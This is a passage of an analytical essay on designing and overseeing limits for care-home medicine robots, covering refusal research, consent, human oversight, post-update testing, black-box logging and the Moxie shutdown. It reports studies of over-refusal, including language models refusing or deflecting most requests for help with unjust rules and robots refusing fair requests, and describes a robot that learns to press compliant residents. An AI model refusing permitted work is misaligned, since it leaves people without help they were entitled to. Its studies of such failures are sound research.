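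The robot may also be wrong about p. If it estimates a 1% chance of error when the true figure is 5%, it never asks, and over 100 such decisions it makes about five mistakes with a total harm of 250, compared with 100 for asking every time. Tomašev and colleagues warn that current AI models tend to be overconfident even when they have the facts wrong. A designer can compare the robot's estimates with its record, but confirming a low error rate takes many cases. A robot that errs 2% of the time still has about a 13% chance of making no mistakes in 100 decisions.

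Finally, nobody may answer. The designer and operator then need a default for each kind of decision, and they have to choose it before the robot starts work. These are proposals for the medicine robot:

| What the robot is unsure about | What it does if nobody answers | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Whether she has already taken her heart tablet | Gives no second tablet, records the dose as unknown and tries the next person on its list | A double dose may be worse than a late one |
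| Whether a visitor may hear about her medicine | Says nothing about it | It can pass the information on later but can't take it back |
| Whether she can safely stand up alone | Stays beside her, asks her to wait and keeps calling a carer | She is still free to stand |
| Whether she means it when she says she no longer wants to live | Stays with her, calls the next contact and then the emergency services | Waiting could cost her life |

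In general, the robot should take whichever action is easiest to undo, and it should never treat silence as approval for an irreversible one. Doing nothing can also be unsafe, as Scheutz's example of the patient in pain shows.

### Grounds for refusing

A robot can refuse clearly wrong instructions without consulting anyone. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, list five conditions that an instruction must meet before a robot accepts it. The robot must know how to do the task, be physically able to do it, and be free to do it now given its other goals. Its social role must also oblige it to obey the speaker, and the task must not violate any norm. The robot's role does not oblige it to obey the son's request for two tablets, and the request probably violates a norm as well.

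Checking the conditions separately lets the robot give a specific reason for refusing. Briggs and Scheutz demonstrated this with a Nao robot standing at the edge of a surface. When a person told it to walk forward, it replied that there was no support ahead. When the person repeated the order, the robot objected that this was unsafe. After the person promised to catch it and gave the command again, it walked.

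The explanation was useful because the person could do something about the problem. But the robot took a promise on trust. If it treated the tablets the same way, the son could overcome its objection just by saying that the doctor had agreed. So the robot should accept a statement that removes an objection only if the speaker has the authority to make it or the robot has checked it. Briggs and Scheutz's software already distinguishes supervisors from administrators, who can give orders that supervisors can't. It was a proof of concept, and the researchers had written its explanations by hand for each type of failure.

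The condition about social roles can mislead a robot in a care home. Briggs, Williams and colleagues give an example in *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'*. A resident asks a robot to follow her because she needs help in her room, and the robot goes, although its job is to be available in the common area. They class this as a mistake about its role, and perhaps it is, but a robot that just refused might leave someone who was ill. The robot should find out what is wrong and call a carer.

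People take robots' objections seriously, at least in the laboratory. Briggs and colleagues describe experiments in which participants told a Nao robot to knock down towers of drink cans, including a red one they had just seen it build. The robot protested about the red tower, showed increasing distress, and gave in after three more requests. When other towers were still standing, nearly everyone responded to the protest by sending the robot to one of those instead. Between a third and a half of participants stopped before the robot gave in.

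A hidden operator controlled the robot, so the experiments tested how people react when a robot objects, not whether a robot can tell when to object. The robot's displays of distress are also a poor model for care, because a robot that sounds hurt when a resident asks for a biscuit is manipulating her, even if the biscuit is bad for her. She would be freer to disagree if the robot simply gave its reason for objecting.

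### Questions that imply consent

By asking for clarification, a robot can imply that it is willing to do what someone wants. Suppose a resident's daughter says, "Hide the tablet in her yoghurt," and the resident has two tablets. If the robot asks whether the daughter means the white one or the yellow one, it implies that it would hide at least one of them. It may give this impression even if its governor would block both.

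Jackson and Williams tested this effect with videos of a Pepper robot. Participants first saw a short scene showing that a laboratory computer was running someone's experiment. Some then saw a person tell the robot to inspect "the computer", and others saw the person tell it to knock "the computer" over. In both cases, the robot asked whether the person meant the computer on the left or the one on the right. Before and after, participants rated whether knocking over a computer would be morally permissible, and whether the robot would think so.

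Jackson and Williams report in *On Perceived Social and Moral Agency in Natural Language Capable Robots* that after a robot asked which computer to knock over, people thought it more likely that the robot saw nothing wrong with knocking one over. The participants also rated the act as more permissible themselves. The pattern was the same with written dialogues. But the study measured ratings within one short session, which can't show a lasting change in anyone's morals. It also didn't test a human speaker, so a person asking the same question might have had the same effect or a larger one.

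The cause is the order in which the software works. In many systems the robot asks as soon as it notices that a phrase is ambiguous, before it has considered whether the request is acceptable. Jackson and Williams (2022), in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, reverse the order. Their robot lists the possible meanings, simulates each one, and discards any that it can't or may not carry out. What it says next depends on how many are left:

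- If none are left, it explains what is wrong with each.
- If one is left, it says that it assumes the speaker meant this one, and starts.
- If several are left, it asks about those and leaves out the rest.

In an experiment with human participants, this removed both problems. The daughter would now hear that the robot can't hide either tablet.

The middle case still needs care. Suppose the resident says, "Tell my daughter I'm not taking these," and has two daughters, only one of whom is on her list of people who may hear about her medicine. The robot would assume she meant the daughter on the list. Jackson and Williams point out that this assumption can never lead the robot to do something forbidden, but she may have meant the other daughter and not want the one on the list to know. If the message can't be recalled, the robot should wait for the resident to confirm which daughter she meant.

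The wording of a refusal matters too. Briggs and colleagues describe an experiment in which 58 people watched Pepper teach two players a board game. When one player left the room, the other asked the robot either to give a hint about winning or to check whether there was money in the absent player's wallet. The robot either asked a mild question ("Are you sure that you should be asking me...") or rebuked the player, saying the request was wrong.

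Participants thought the rebuke was too harsh for the hint, and they liked the robot less for it. They thought the mild question was not harsh enough for the wallet, though the evidence for this was weaker and they didn't clearly like the robot less. Neither wording changed how wrong they thought the request was. This suggests that a robot in doubt should refuse gently but make clear that it is refusing.

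### A benchmark for refusal

A useful test of refusal has to count needless refusals as well as harm. *When Robots Say No* (Kuzmenko and Shvai, 2025) does this with a simulation called the Empathic Ethical Disobedience (EED) Gym. A simulated person gives commands, some of them risky. The robot receives an imperfect estimate of the risk and figures for the person's trust and mood, then picks one of seven responses. It can comply, ask for clarification, propose an alternative, or refuse in one of four styles: plainly, with a neutral explanation, with empathy, or "constructively", by adding a safer suggestion. The robot cannot hand over to another person, which limits what we can learn from the simulation about care homes.

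A robot that always obeyed caused harm on 70.2% of risky commands, compared with 25.8% for one that refused whenever the estimated risk passed a fixed threshold. Kuzmenko and Shvai then trained four programs by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards and penalties. They tested each program with the kinds of user it had trained on, and again with unfamiliar users and disturbed conditions, such as noisier risk estimates.

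| Range across the four trained programs | Familiar users | Unfamiliar users and disturbed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Risky commands on which the robot obeyed and harm followed | 1.3–1.9% | 8.3–11.4% |
| Refusals per episode | 14.2–16.9 | 25.5–31.2 |
| Simulated trust, from 0 to 1 | 0.94–0.99 | 0.46–0.58 |

Under disturbed conditions the programs refused far more often and still caused several times as much harm. The safest program used action masking, which removes the option to comply when the risk is high. Kuzmenko and Shvai write in their summary that masking "eliminates" unsafe compliance, but this program still caused harm on 1.3% of risky commands with familiar users and 8.3% in the harder test. A mask presumably fails when the risk estimate behind it is wrong, just as the handover rule fails when p is wrong. The harm figures also leave out risky commands that the robot obeyed without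 causing harm, so they understate how often it chose wrongly.

Removing the options to clarify and to propose alternatives worsened the results more than any other change. For a standard program with familiar users, the harm rate rose from 1.7% to 5.0%, and a 0-to-1 score for how well its refusals matched the risky commands fell from 0.81 to 0.46. This is a good argument for giving a robot more choices than obeying or refusing a command.

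The findings about trust are less reliable, because the simulation uses a formula that raises the simulated person's trust whenever the robot explains a refusal. Kuzmenko and Shvai based the formula on a survey of 54 people, mostly aged 18 to 24 and living in Ukraine. Each read ten short scenes in which someone gave a robot a clearly risky order, such as lifting a crate above its rated capacity, and the robot obeyed, refused with empathy or refused constructively. On a seven-point scale, average trust was 2.84 when the robot obeyed, 6.11 when it refused with empathy and 6.20 when it refused constructively.

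People evidently prefer a robot that refuses a dangerous order. But nobody in the survey saw a refusal without an explanation, so the survey can't show that explanations help. Every order was also risky, so it can't show how people react when a robot refuses an order it should have followed.

### When the rule is what's wrong

Sometimes an unreasonable rule forbids a reasonable request. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested how language models respond to people who want to get around bad rules. A model wrote 1,290 requests for help. In the control cases, the rule was fair. In the rest, the authority had no right to make the rule, the rule was unjust or absurd, someone applied it unfairly, or the user had a good reason for an exception. The authorities ranged from governments to landlords and schools. Automated checks removed cases in which a reasonable person might have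 defended the rule.

Across 18 model versions from seven families, only 24.6% of responses to the bad-rule cases contained advice the user could act on. The other 75.4% were refusals or what Pattison and colleagues call deflections, such as sympathy or a suggestion to see a lawyer. Even when a request didn't need information that could be dangerous in other hands, the models gave no usable help 59.6% of the time. In more than half of the unhelpful responses, the model discussed whether the rule deserved obedience.

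Making models more willing to help is not enough, because they may also help when the rule is fair. Grok 4 helped in 58% of the bad-rule cases, but also in 33.5% of the fair-rule controls. The GPT-5.4 models helped in about 8% to 11% of the bad-rule cases.

Pattison and colleagues tested text models from early 2026, not robots, so their 75% figure is not the rate at which care robots enforce bad rules. Users in the study also stated the relevant facts clearly enough to judge the rule, whereas a robot has to work them out from what it sees and hears. A robot also has more reason to hesitate than a chatbot giving advice, because it would carry out the action itself. If it opens the garden door at night for a resident who turns out to be confused, she may freeze.

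The tendency probably carries over to robots that use such models to interpret requests, and its effects could be worse. A care home might forbid its robot to fetch outdoor coats after six because the staff would rather not watch the garden. Suppose a resident of sound mind wants to sit outside then but can't reach her own coat. She can't simply ask another robot, and even if this one refuses kindly and offers her tea by the window, it has kept her indoors for the staff's convenience.

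Kuzmenko and Shvai give their programs a bonus for offering an alternative, while Pattison and colleagues count the same behaviour as a deflection if the user still can't do what she asked. Both approaches are reasonable for the cases the researchers had in mind. Suggesting something safer is helpful when the request is dangerous, as with the crate, but it is evasive when the rule itself is at fault.

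The robot shouldn't decide alone that the home's rule is unjust, because it might not know why the rule exists. It should pass the resident's objection to someone who didn't write the rule, such as the clinician who handles disputes. An operator can test for blind refusal before the robot starts work by giving it a few bad rules along with good ones and checking whether it ever questions the bad ones.

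### Approval, veto and limits set in advance

In Formosa's in-the-loop design a person approves each action, and in the on-the-loop design a person can veto it. A third method is to set limits in advance and review the results afterwards. If a care home's robot makes 200 small decisions a night and the nurse needs 30 seconds to judge each one, approving them all would take her an hour and forty minutes. With a veto, she would have to notice the one bad decision among 200 while looking after forty residents. If the home sets limits beforehand, she hears only about the exceptions, though this depends on the limits being well chosen.

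Approval becomes a weaker safeguard with use, even though it looks like the strictest of the three. Suppose the robot sends 60 requests a night and 59 of them are fine. A nurse who presses "approve" without reading will be right 98% of the time and save half an hour, and nothing makes the one bad request stand out. Automatic approval is therefore a predictable response to the workload, even from a careful nurse. The button may also change how responsible she feels for the result.

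The evidence for this comes mainly from other kinds of automation. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, draw on research into how people supervise automated systems. People find monitoring the hardest part of the job to keep doing well, because their attention drifts and they get used to anomalies. Baum, Kiener and colleagues also cite empirical work by Faas and colleagues on how a human in the loop can make a decision look legitimate without really controlling it. None of this work measures how many of a robot's requests nurses in a care home would approve unread. Tomašev and colleagues call it crucial to find out how many AI agents one person can oversee without excessive fatigue, but they give no number.

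If the nurse properly reads only a share r of the robot's requests and approves the rest automatically, asking prevents only that share of the errors. The robot should then ask if r × p × H > C, where p is the probability of an error, H is the harm it would do and C is the burden of interrupting her. With H = 50, C = 1 and a nurse who reads one request in four, the threshold for p rises from 2% to 8%. If the robot kept asking at 2%, she would approve most of the extra requests unread, and she might read even fewer overall. A better remedy is to stop sending her decisions that the home could have settled in advance, so that a message from the robot usually means something is wrong.

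Whether a person is in control, then, can't depend only on whether she pressed a button. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for meaningful human control, which Baum and colleagues restate:

- **Tracking.** The system's behaviour responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. If the reasons were different, it would behave differently.
- **Tracing.** At least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and is in a position to take moral responsibility for it.

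The Andersons' medicine calculation tracks the physician's reasons for concern but not the resident's reasons for refusing. The tracing condition is not met if the physician who entered the figures doesn't know how the robot uses them and the manager doesn't know that the robot mishears soft voices. A home could meet both the tracking and tracing conditions without approving individual messages, and having a nurse approve every message without reading it would meet neither.

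The difficult part of the tracking condition is deciding which reasons are "relevant." A manager's wish for a quiet night is a reason in a sense, and a robot could track it perfectly by reporting nothing. Baum and colleagues follow the philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp in holding that the system should track the considerations that count for or against an action, not just those that motivate the person in charge.

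They also distinguish reasons close to an action, such as the intention to send this message now, from more distant ones, such as a commitment to treat people fairly. An agent can respond well to close reasons but badly to distant ones. In their example, a researcher's AI secretary declines each meeting for a good reason, such as a slot that is already taken. But over a week, most of the meetings it declines are with her students, which she would never have wanted. The medicine robot might similarly leave residents alone whenever it can't make out their answers. Each decision would be defensible, but after a month the residents with the weakest voices could have missed the most doses.

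Approving each action wouldn't reveal this pattern, and a later review would reveal it only after the harm. Baum and colleagues therefore propose anticipatory oversight, in which the person in charge writes down in advance what the agent should respect. They call this document a normative agenda, and it has four parts. For the medicine robot it might look like this:

- Purposes: to help residents take the medicines they have agreed to take.
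- Boundaries: no more than two reminders, and no messages to relatives whom the resident hasn't chosen.
- Considerations for cases the rules don't settle: a competent resident's refusal counts even when the drug matters, and a weak voice is no reason for worse care.
- Conditions for calling a person: an answer it can't understand twice in a row, a new drug, or a sudden change in what she usually does.

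After the robot has worked for a while, the person compares its record with the agenda and revises the agenda. A manager who found the missed doses would add a rule about soft voices. This works only if the agenda can express reasons as well as fixed rules, people can read the robot's record in a reasonable time, and changes reach the robot quickly. When a system can't meet these conditions, Baum and colleagues would postpone using it for high-risk work.

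Anticipatory oversight fits the medicine robot well, but its proponents acknowledge that an organisation could produce an impressive agenda and regular inspection records without controlling anything. Their account covers one person supervising software and leaves out cases where several people share the oversight or the overseer is an institution. Both are true of a care home, so the agenda there would have to state whose part of it prevails when the resident, the prescriber and the manager disagree, as in the earlier proposal for dividing the decisions about medicine.

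### Consent through a chain of robots

A patient may agree to one robot's help and then receive it from another. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (Haklidir, 2026) describes a patient who agrees that a robot nurse may assist with her "daily care". The robot nurse assigns a pharmacy robot to deliver her medicine, and the pharmacy robot assigns a bedside robot to give it to her. Hours later, the bedside robot offers her the drug. She has never spoken to it, and it has no information about what she said, what she meant or how she felt when she agreed.

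A chain of AI agents can go wrong even when each step looks reasonable by itself. Tomašev and colleagues explain this danger with the "zone of indifference", the range of orders that a subordinate carries out without thinking. Current AI agents usually comply unless a request triggers a safety filter, so a small misunderstanding can pass down a long chain of agents unquestioned. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to notice when a request is technically safe but ambiguous in context, and then to challenge it or ask a person.

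Haklidir proposes a score, from 0 to 1, for when a robot should ask the patient again:

Γ = 0.4 × irreversibility + 0.2 × delay + 0.2 × length of chain + 0.2 × ambiguity

Each item also runs from 0 to 1. In the example, giving the drug scores 0.6 for irreversibility. Three hours have passed out of a maximum of eight (0.375), the chain has three robots out of a maximum of five (0.6), and "daily care" is moderately ambiguous (0.3). The total is 0.495, which is above a threshold of 0.45, so the robot has to ask. Moving a pillow scores 0.215, so the robot can go ahead. Actions with an irreversibility of 0.7 or more need the person's direct consent, whatever the total.

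The weights and threshold are illustrative, and small changes alter the result. If one hour had passed instead of three, the total would be 0.445 and the score would not require the robot to ask, even though the patient had not agreed to anything more. The 0.6 is also debatable, since Haklidir writes elsewhere in the paper that nobody can recover medicine once a patient has taken it, and a value of 0.7 would make consent compulsory.

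Two simpler parts of the proposal protect her better. The system keeps a list of what she agreed to, and medicine isn't on it. A robot also may not pass her consent on to another robot without her permission.

A single robot can also infer consent that nobody gave. Haklidir mentions a design by Falcone and colleagues in which robots adjust their own autonomy according to their estimate of what a person thinks and wants. If such a robot closes a resident's curtains because it predicts she would like that, a wrong prediction does little harm. But if it tells her daughter about the resident's refusals because it predicts she would want that, it has replaced her consent with a prediction and given her no chance to say no, even if the prediction is correct.

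When robots pass along the task of giving someone medicine, the last robot is usually standing next to the person whose consent it needs. It can tell her what the tablet is and ask whether she wants it, which takes a few seconds and interrupts nobody else. If she can't understand the question, the robot should call the nurse, no matter how many robots handled the task before it.

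## Keeping the limits working after the robot is in use

Limits can stop working while a robot is in use, even if nobody decides to remove them. When a medicine robot arrives, tests might have shown that it gives at most two reminders per dose and tells the nurse about every refused heart tablet. A year later it may have a new language model, a worn microphone and different residents, and either limit could fail without an error message.

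### How limits stop working

| What changes | How the failure shows | What check finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Software or model update | The robot responds differently to a familiar request, for instance by treating "not just now" as a refusal | Run the same tests on the old and new versions and look at every difference |
| Learning on the job | It presses residents who usually give in and leaves the ones who complain alone | Compare its treatment of different residents each month, and test the robot in its current state, not a factory copy |
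| Operator settings | The nurse hears about refusals later than before, because someone lengthened the delay on a busy night | Compare the settings with the approved ones automatically every day |
| Worn sensors | It records more unknown doses for residents with soft voices | Play it recorded phrases at a fixed volume, and show it full and empty pill cups |
| New place or user | It mistakes a visitor for the resident, or mishears people in a room that echoes | Supervise it in the new room, or with the new resident, before it works alone |
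| What people accept | Residents stop answering it or ask staff to keep it out | Interview residents privately on fixed dates |

Some of these failures are easy to miss. A resident will probably complain if the robot reminds her five times, but if it stops reporting refused heart tablets, the nurse gets fewer messages, which looks as if more residents are taking their tablets. To catch this, a staff member could play a resident once a week, refuse a dummy heart tablet and check that the message arrives.

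An update can change a robot's character without changing any written limit. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) describes users who felt they had lost a particular companion after its persona changed. A medicine robot that became more charming after an update might persuade more residents to take their tablets while keeping to its limit of two reminders each.

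A user may change faster than a learning robot updates its picture of her. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) warns that stored information can entrench outdated assumptions. For example, a resident who joked about refusing her tablets in spring may be depressed by autumn, and the robot may mistake a serious refusal for another joke. The paper discusses selective forgetting as one remedy. But the robot shouldn't forget that she doesn't want her daughter told. The designer should therefore store such choices as settings, separately from what the robot has learned.

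Children change even faster, so a limit that suited a four-year-old may be wrong for the same child at eight. *I don't Want You to Die* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) cites a four-year study in which 18 of 19 families kept a reading robot after the children had outgrown it.

Moxie, a talking robot for children, had several of these weaknesses. Moxie Robots, a company that relaunched it, told parents that the robot couldn't recognise faces and treated whoever spoke as its paired child. Background noise made its memory less accurate, and an echo could make it turn towards the wall. If a medicine robot did the same with its patient, it could take a visiting son's refusal of tablets as his mother's.

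### What 500 successful tests show

Suppose the designer tests the robot on 500 requests where a limit matters, and the limit never fails. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If the robot fails with probability p on each request and the tests are independent, the chance of 500 successes in a row is (1 − p)^500. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^500 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/500) ≈ 0.006

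If the failure rate were above 0.6%, the robot would pass all 500 tests less than 5% of the time. At 20 relevant requests a day, a rate of 0.6% means 0.12 failures a day, or about one every eight days. The robot may fail much less often, but 500 tests are too few to show it. To rule out more than one failure a year by the same standard, the designer would need about 21,900 tests without a failure. One failure in the original 500 would raise the upper bound on the failure rate from 0.6% to about 0.9%.

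The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and representative. Testing ten situations with fifty rewordings each is closer to running ten tests than 500, because a robot that mishandles a situation will probably mishandle most of its rewordings. The test requests should also resemble what this home's residents say, in their own voices and with the television on. Benchmark scores have the same limitation.

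An update invalidates the result because the 500 successes came from the old version. The new version is untested, and the calculation does not justify applying the old results to it. If an engineer has only changed the colour of a light, it is reasonable to keep most of the old evidence. But nobody can tell by inspecting a change to a language model which of its answers will stay the same.

A mathematical proof about a small coded governor remains valid as long as the governor's code stays the same, but the governor may depend on a model that has changed. For example, suppose the governor allows two reminders about medicine and relies on a model to label them. If an update makes the model miss more of these remarks, the resident could hear five reminders before the governor counts two.

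The home could gather new evidence by checking the robot's work after the update. At 20 requests a day, checking 500 would take 25 days. If the robot were updated monthly without retesting beforehand, then for most of its time in use the home would have less evidence about it than on the day it arrived.

### A maintenance procedure

A care home and its supplier could write the following procedure into their contract:

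1. Keep a record of every limit. Each entry gives the limit, its reason, its owner, the part of the system that enforces it, the test for it and the last version that passed. The resident owns her own reminder setting, for example, while the home owns the maximum of two. Without a recorded reason, a new manager can't tell an important limit from a leftover one.
2. Control who can change it. The owner can change a limit within the approved range, but going outside that range takes a second person as well. The system logs who made the change, when, and the old and new values. If a night nurse needs an exception, it expires in the morning.
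3. Retest before each update. The home turns off automatic updates for anything that affects medicine. If the language model runs on someone else's servers, the contract should fix the version and require notice of changes. The tests should include some that the designer hasn't seen, because a designer can tune a robot to a familiar test. One robot then tries the update before the others get it.
4. Keep a way to return to the previous version. The home backs up the settings and what the robot has learned as well as the software, since the old software may misread information that the new version has changed.
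5. Review incidents, including near misses such as a wrong tablet that a nurse caught in time. Each review ends with a new test, so that the next version has to handle the same situation.
6. Set dates for reconsidering the limits with residents, perhaps after the first month and then every six months. A change in a resident's health or capacity should bring the date forward.

Retesting can conflict with security. If an update fixes a flaw that attackers are already using, waiting two weeks for tests leaves residents exposed, and returning to the old version brings the flaw back. The home can install the update at once and take the robot off the medicine round until it passes the tests.

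The last step is easy to do badly, because residents who no longer mind the robot's reports may have found them useful or may have given up objecting. A general question about satisfaction won't distinguish the two. Someone who doesn't work for the manager could ask a resident about a particular choice, such as whether the robot should stop telling the nurse about a vitamin pill, and make the change if the resident wants it. Residents who moved in after the home set its limits need to be asked about every limit.

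### The ethical black box

An incident review depends on finding out what the robot did. In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box" for robots, modelled on the flight data recorders in aircraft. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues developed this into a draft standard in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022). They think it would be irresponsible to put a social robot to work without a black box.

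The box stores time-stamped records of what the robot's sensors detected, the commands sent to its motors, what the motors did, and what the robot decided, ideally with the reasons. It can also store the text of requests and replies, the strength of the wireless connection, sound clips and camera pictures. A separate record names the manufacturer and a responsible person. Data flow only from the robot into the box, so the box can't affect the robot's behaviour. When the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest.

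Winfield and colleagues argue that without such records, investigators would find it difficult or impossible to establish what happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again. Imagine that a resident collapses after missing her heart tablet for three days, and the nurse received no message. The log for one morning might contain these entries:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 8:00:05 | Offered heart tablet |
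| 8:00:11 | Heard: "Take it away, please" |
| 8:00:12 | Decision: record tablet as taken. Reason: resident agreed to take it |
| 8:00:13 | Wireless connection strong; no message to send |

The investigator can rule out a lost connection, and the record of limits shows that nobody changed the reporting rule. The robot heard the words correctly but misunderstood them. The investigator then replays the sentence on the previous version. If that version understands it, the update caused the failure, and the home should check every tablet that the robot has recorded as taken since the update.

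*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) proposes that the box also record the ethical governor's internal states, so that an investigator could find out exactly why the robot made a wrong decision. This is realistic for a governor that counts reminders, but much less so for a language model, whose internal states are vast lists of numbers and whose stated reasons may not be what produced its answer. If a robot uses a language model, the box should at least record the model's version, instructions and inputs, so that investigators can repeat the request many times.

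The 2022 draft has gaps that a buyer should know about. Every field for what the robot sensed, did or decided is optional, so a box could comply while recording little more than the time. The draft protects each record with a checksum, a short code calculated from the contents, but it specifies a kind meant to catch accidental damage, so someone with access could alter a record and calculate a new code. New records also overwrite old ones once the box is full. A box that has room for 10,000 records and writes one every second holds less than three hours of them, so the record of the morning's refusal would be gone by lunchtime.

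A larger memory would solve the last problem but reduce privacy. An aircraft's recorder covers people at work, whereas a robot's could record a resident undressing, her phone calls, and visitors who never agreed to be recorded. The recording would also include the refusals she chose to keep from her daughter. Once the record exists, relatives, managers and insurers may ask to see it.

The home could keep records of the robot's decisions and settings for several months but overwrite sound and pictures within minutes, unless someone falls, presses the stop button or complains. A person independent of the manager could control access, and the resident could read her own record. People often notice a missed tablet only the next day, when the sound has gone. A written transcript limited to conversations about medicine would still reveal the mistake over "take it away", but no one could check whether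 the robot had transcribed her words correctly. Losing the sound is probably acceptable for a robot in someone's bedroom.

### Moxie and the end of service

Someone has to do all this maintenance. In December 2024 the American company Embodied announced that it was closing because an investor had withdrawn. Its robot Moxie, which had sold for $799 and was for children aged 5 to 10, needed a constant connection to AI on remote servers, according to Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024). Embodied told parents in its *Closing FAQs* that Moxie would stop working, probably within days, and that there would be no refunds, repairs or support staff. The company supplied a letter to help them explain this to their children. Longreads (2026) quotes a child in an online video who wailed, "I don't want her to leave."

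At least one of Moxie's limits depended on Embodied too. According to Mozilla Foundation's *Moxie Robot*, Google's software transcribed what the child said, and if Embodied's software had no answer, part of the transcript could go to OpenAI. Embodied filtered OpenAI's answer before Moxie said it to the child.

Embodied had told parents that nobody could replicate its servers locally, but by the end of January 2025 it had released OpenMoxie, software that lets a household run a substitute server on its own computer. Embodied's *OpenMoxie Release* warned owners to install a final update before the original servers closed, no later than 30 January. DeSciL's *OpenMoxie*, a copy of the project's code and instructions, lists reading and daily missions among the activities that still work, but not some newer ones.

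Moxie Robots later bought the rights and offered to reactivate old robots for $39 a month. The company received none of the children's data, so the robots no longer remembered the children, and about 5% of the robots had missed a 2022 update that they needed. The business site Inc. Russia reports that the company then announced that it was closing and told users to delete their data and move to OpenMoxie.

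OpenMoxie leaves parents with decisions that a robot's designer would normally make. Techdirt's *Embodied Is Actually Trying To Release ‘Moxie’ Robots To The Open Source* quotes Embodied's plan to let owners "modify her capabilities", but the company left them fully responsible for maintaining the software, without updates or security patches. A skilled parent could set stricter limits than the company had, while another might connect the robot to a chatbot without a filter. Many families couldn't do either, and Yang and colleagues criticise the project for its high technical barrier, late notice and lack of support.

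In a 2025 study, Yang and colleagues showed 72 American adults a video of children's reactions to the closure and asked who was responsible and whether the service should have to continue. Participants most often named the company, but many also named parents, developers or the government. They were almost evenly divided over continuing the service. Some opponents asked who would pay for a bankrupt company's servers, and others thought the children's attachment was unhealthy. The participants weren't the affected families, and a video of crying children may have influenced their answers.

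To address the objection about money, the researchers suggest that regulators could require companies to plan for closure before selling a robot, rather than to provide service forever. Companies could do this through insurance, money held in escrow, or a documented transition plan. The researchers also propose that the robot should have three modes: full functions online, fewer on a local network, and basic conversation, stored memories and play with no connection. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) also calls for a closure plan and for telling users in advance that the product may end.

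The limits have to work in each mode. A filter on the company's server can't work when the robot is offline, so the offline mode should include only functions whose limits run on the robot itself. One participant suggested pre-recorded responses. These would make the robot a duller companion, but a person could check all 200 sentences before the company closed, and nobody would need to update the filter afterwards.

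Another option is software escrow, in which a trusted third party holds the code and documentation so that customers can use them if the maker fails. Aaron, in *What Happens When Robots Die?*, recommends escrow along with minimum support periods, and argues that it would have let schools and clinics keep Moxie running. It would help a family less, because the family would still have to pay for servers and test updates. A group of care homes could share the cost of the servers and an engineer to test the updates.

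The medicine robot's maker could also close. Aaron also reports that Aldebaran, which made the Nao that the Andersons programmed, collapsed in 2025. When a companion robot's maker closes, the robot should keep as many harmless functions as it can, because the child will miss it. Jonas, Tanaka and Su (2026), in *Rip Moxie*, found that without a structured farewell, the emotional and technical work fell to parents. A medicine robot should instead give up its riskiest work first. If nobody will test its limits after support ends, the nurse should take back the medicine round that day, even if the robot still seems to work.

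There should also be a plan for the resident's information. Embodied promised to delete personal data when it dissolved, but its terms also let the data pass to a buyer. The Swedish business site Dagens PS reports that China's planned standard for humanoid robots would require makers to destroy personal data irreversibly when a robot is scrapped. Deletion protects privacy, but it can also erase the resident's instruction not to tell her daughter about her vitamin pills. She should have a copy of her settings that the next robot can use and that leaves out the conversations the last one recorded.

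## Who is responsible when a restricted robot does harm

A robot can stay within all its limits and still contribute to a serious injury. Someone then has to explain what happened, and someone may have to pay compensation. The people who wrote the limits have as much to explain as the people who built the robot.

### The twelve-hour delay

Suppose a care home's medicine robot offers a resident her heart tablet at 8:00. She is of sound mind and refuses. The robot reminds her twice, she refuses both times, and it leaves her alone, as its rules require. It will tell the nurse only after 12 hours, at 20:00. At 16:00 the resident collapses. She survives with permanent heart damage, and her doctors think the missed tablet was probably the cause.

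The designer had set the robot to wait one hour before alerting nurses to a missed dose of a heart drug, and let operators choose any delay from zero to 24 hours. The home's manager changed it to 12 hours because nurses complained about alerts for residents who then took their tablets a little late. He didn't ask the prescriber, who would have told him that missing this drug becomes dangerous after about six hours. The nurse on duty didn't know about the change and assumed, because the robot had sent no alert, that everyone had taken their tablets.

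| | Controlled | Knew | Could have prevented the harm by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | The range of delays, the starting value and any warning on the settings screen | That operators adjust delays to suit their staff, but not that this home had chosen 12 hours | Capping the delay for high-risk drugs, or requiring a prescriber's approval for long ones |
| Operator (the manager) | The delay, and what the staff heard about it | That nurses would hear about refusals late, but not how soon this drug mattered | Leaving the delay at one hour, or making one phone call to the prescriber |
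| Nurse | Her own rounds | Nothing about the refusal or the delay | Checking on a resident she had no particular reason to check |
| User (the resident) | Whether she took the tablet | That she had refused, but perhaps not the risk, and not that nobody would hear until the evening | Taking the tablet, or telling someone |

"Could have prevented" is uncertain in every row. With a message at 9:00, the nurse could have explained the risk and checked the resident's pulse during the day, but the resident might still have refused the tablet.

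The manager seems to bear most of the responsibility, and the designer some of it. The resident had a right to refuse the tablet. She accepted going without it, but she did not agree that nobody should know for 12 hours.

Different facts would change who is responsible. If she had understood the risk and the home's independent clinician had stopped all reports about this drug at her request, nobody would be to blame for her collapse. If the designer had fixed the delay at 12 hours and left it out of the manual, the designer would bear most of the responsibility. If the nurse had worried about the delay and told nobody, she would bear some too.

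### Blame, explanation, compensation and repair

People use "responsible" for several duties, which may fall on different people. Someone is to blame only if they did wrong without a good excuse. Not knowing is sometimes an excuse, but a poor one for the manager, who could have found out in five minutes.

The duty to explain extends beyond those at fault. The nurse did nothing wrong, but she can still be expected to tell the family what she saw and when. The manager has to explain why he chose 12 hours, and the designer why the software allowed it. The robot's event log can supply the times but not the manager's reasons.

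Someone can owe compensation without being to blame. An insurer pays for accidents it had no part in, and the law can make a company pay for a defective product even if all its engineers were careful.

Putting things right means treating the resident, apologising to her, and preventing the same harm to anyone else. The manager can shorten the delay that evening, but only the designer can change the permitted range in every other home that uses the robot. If the home's insurer compensates the resident but the delay stays at 12 hours, other residents are still in danger.

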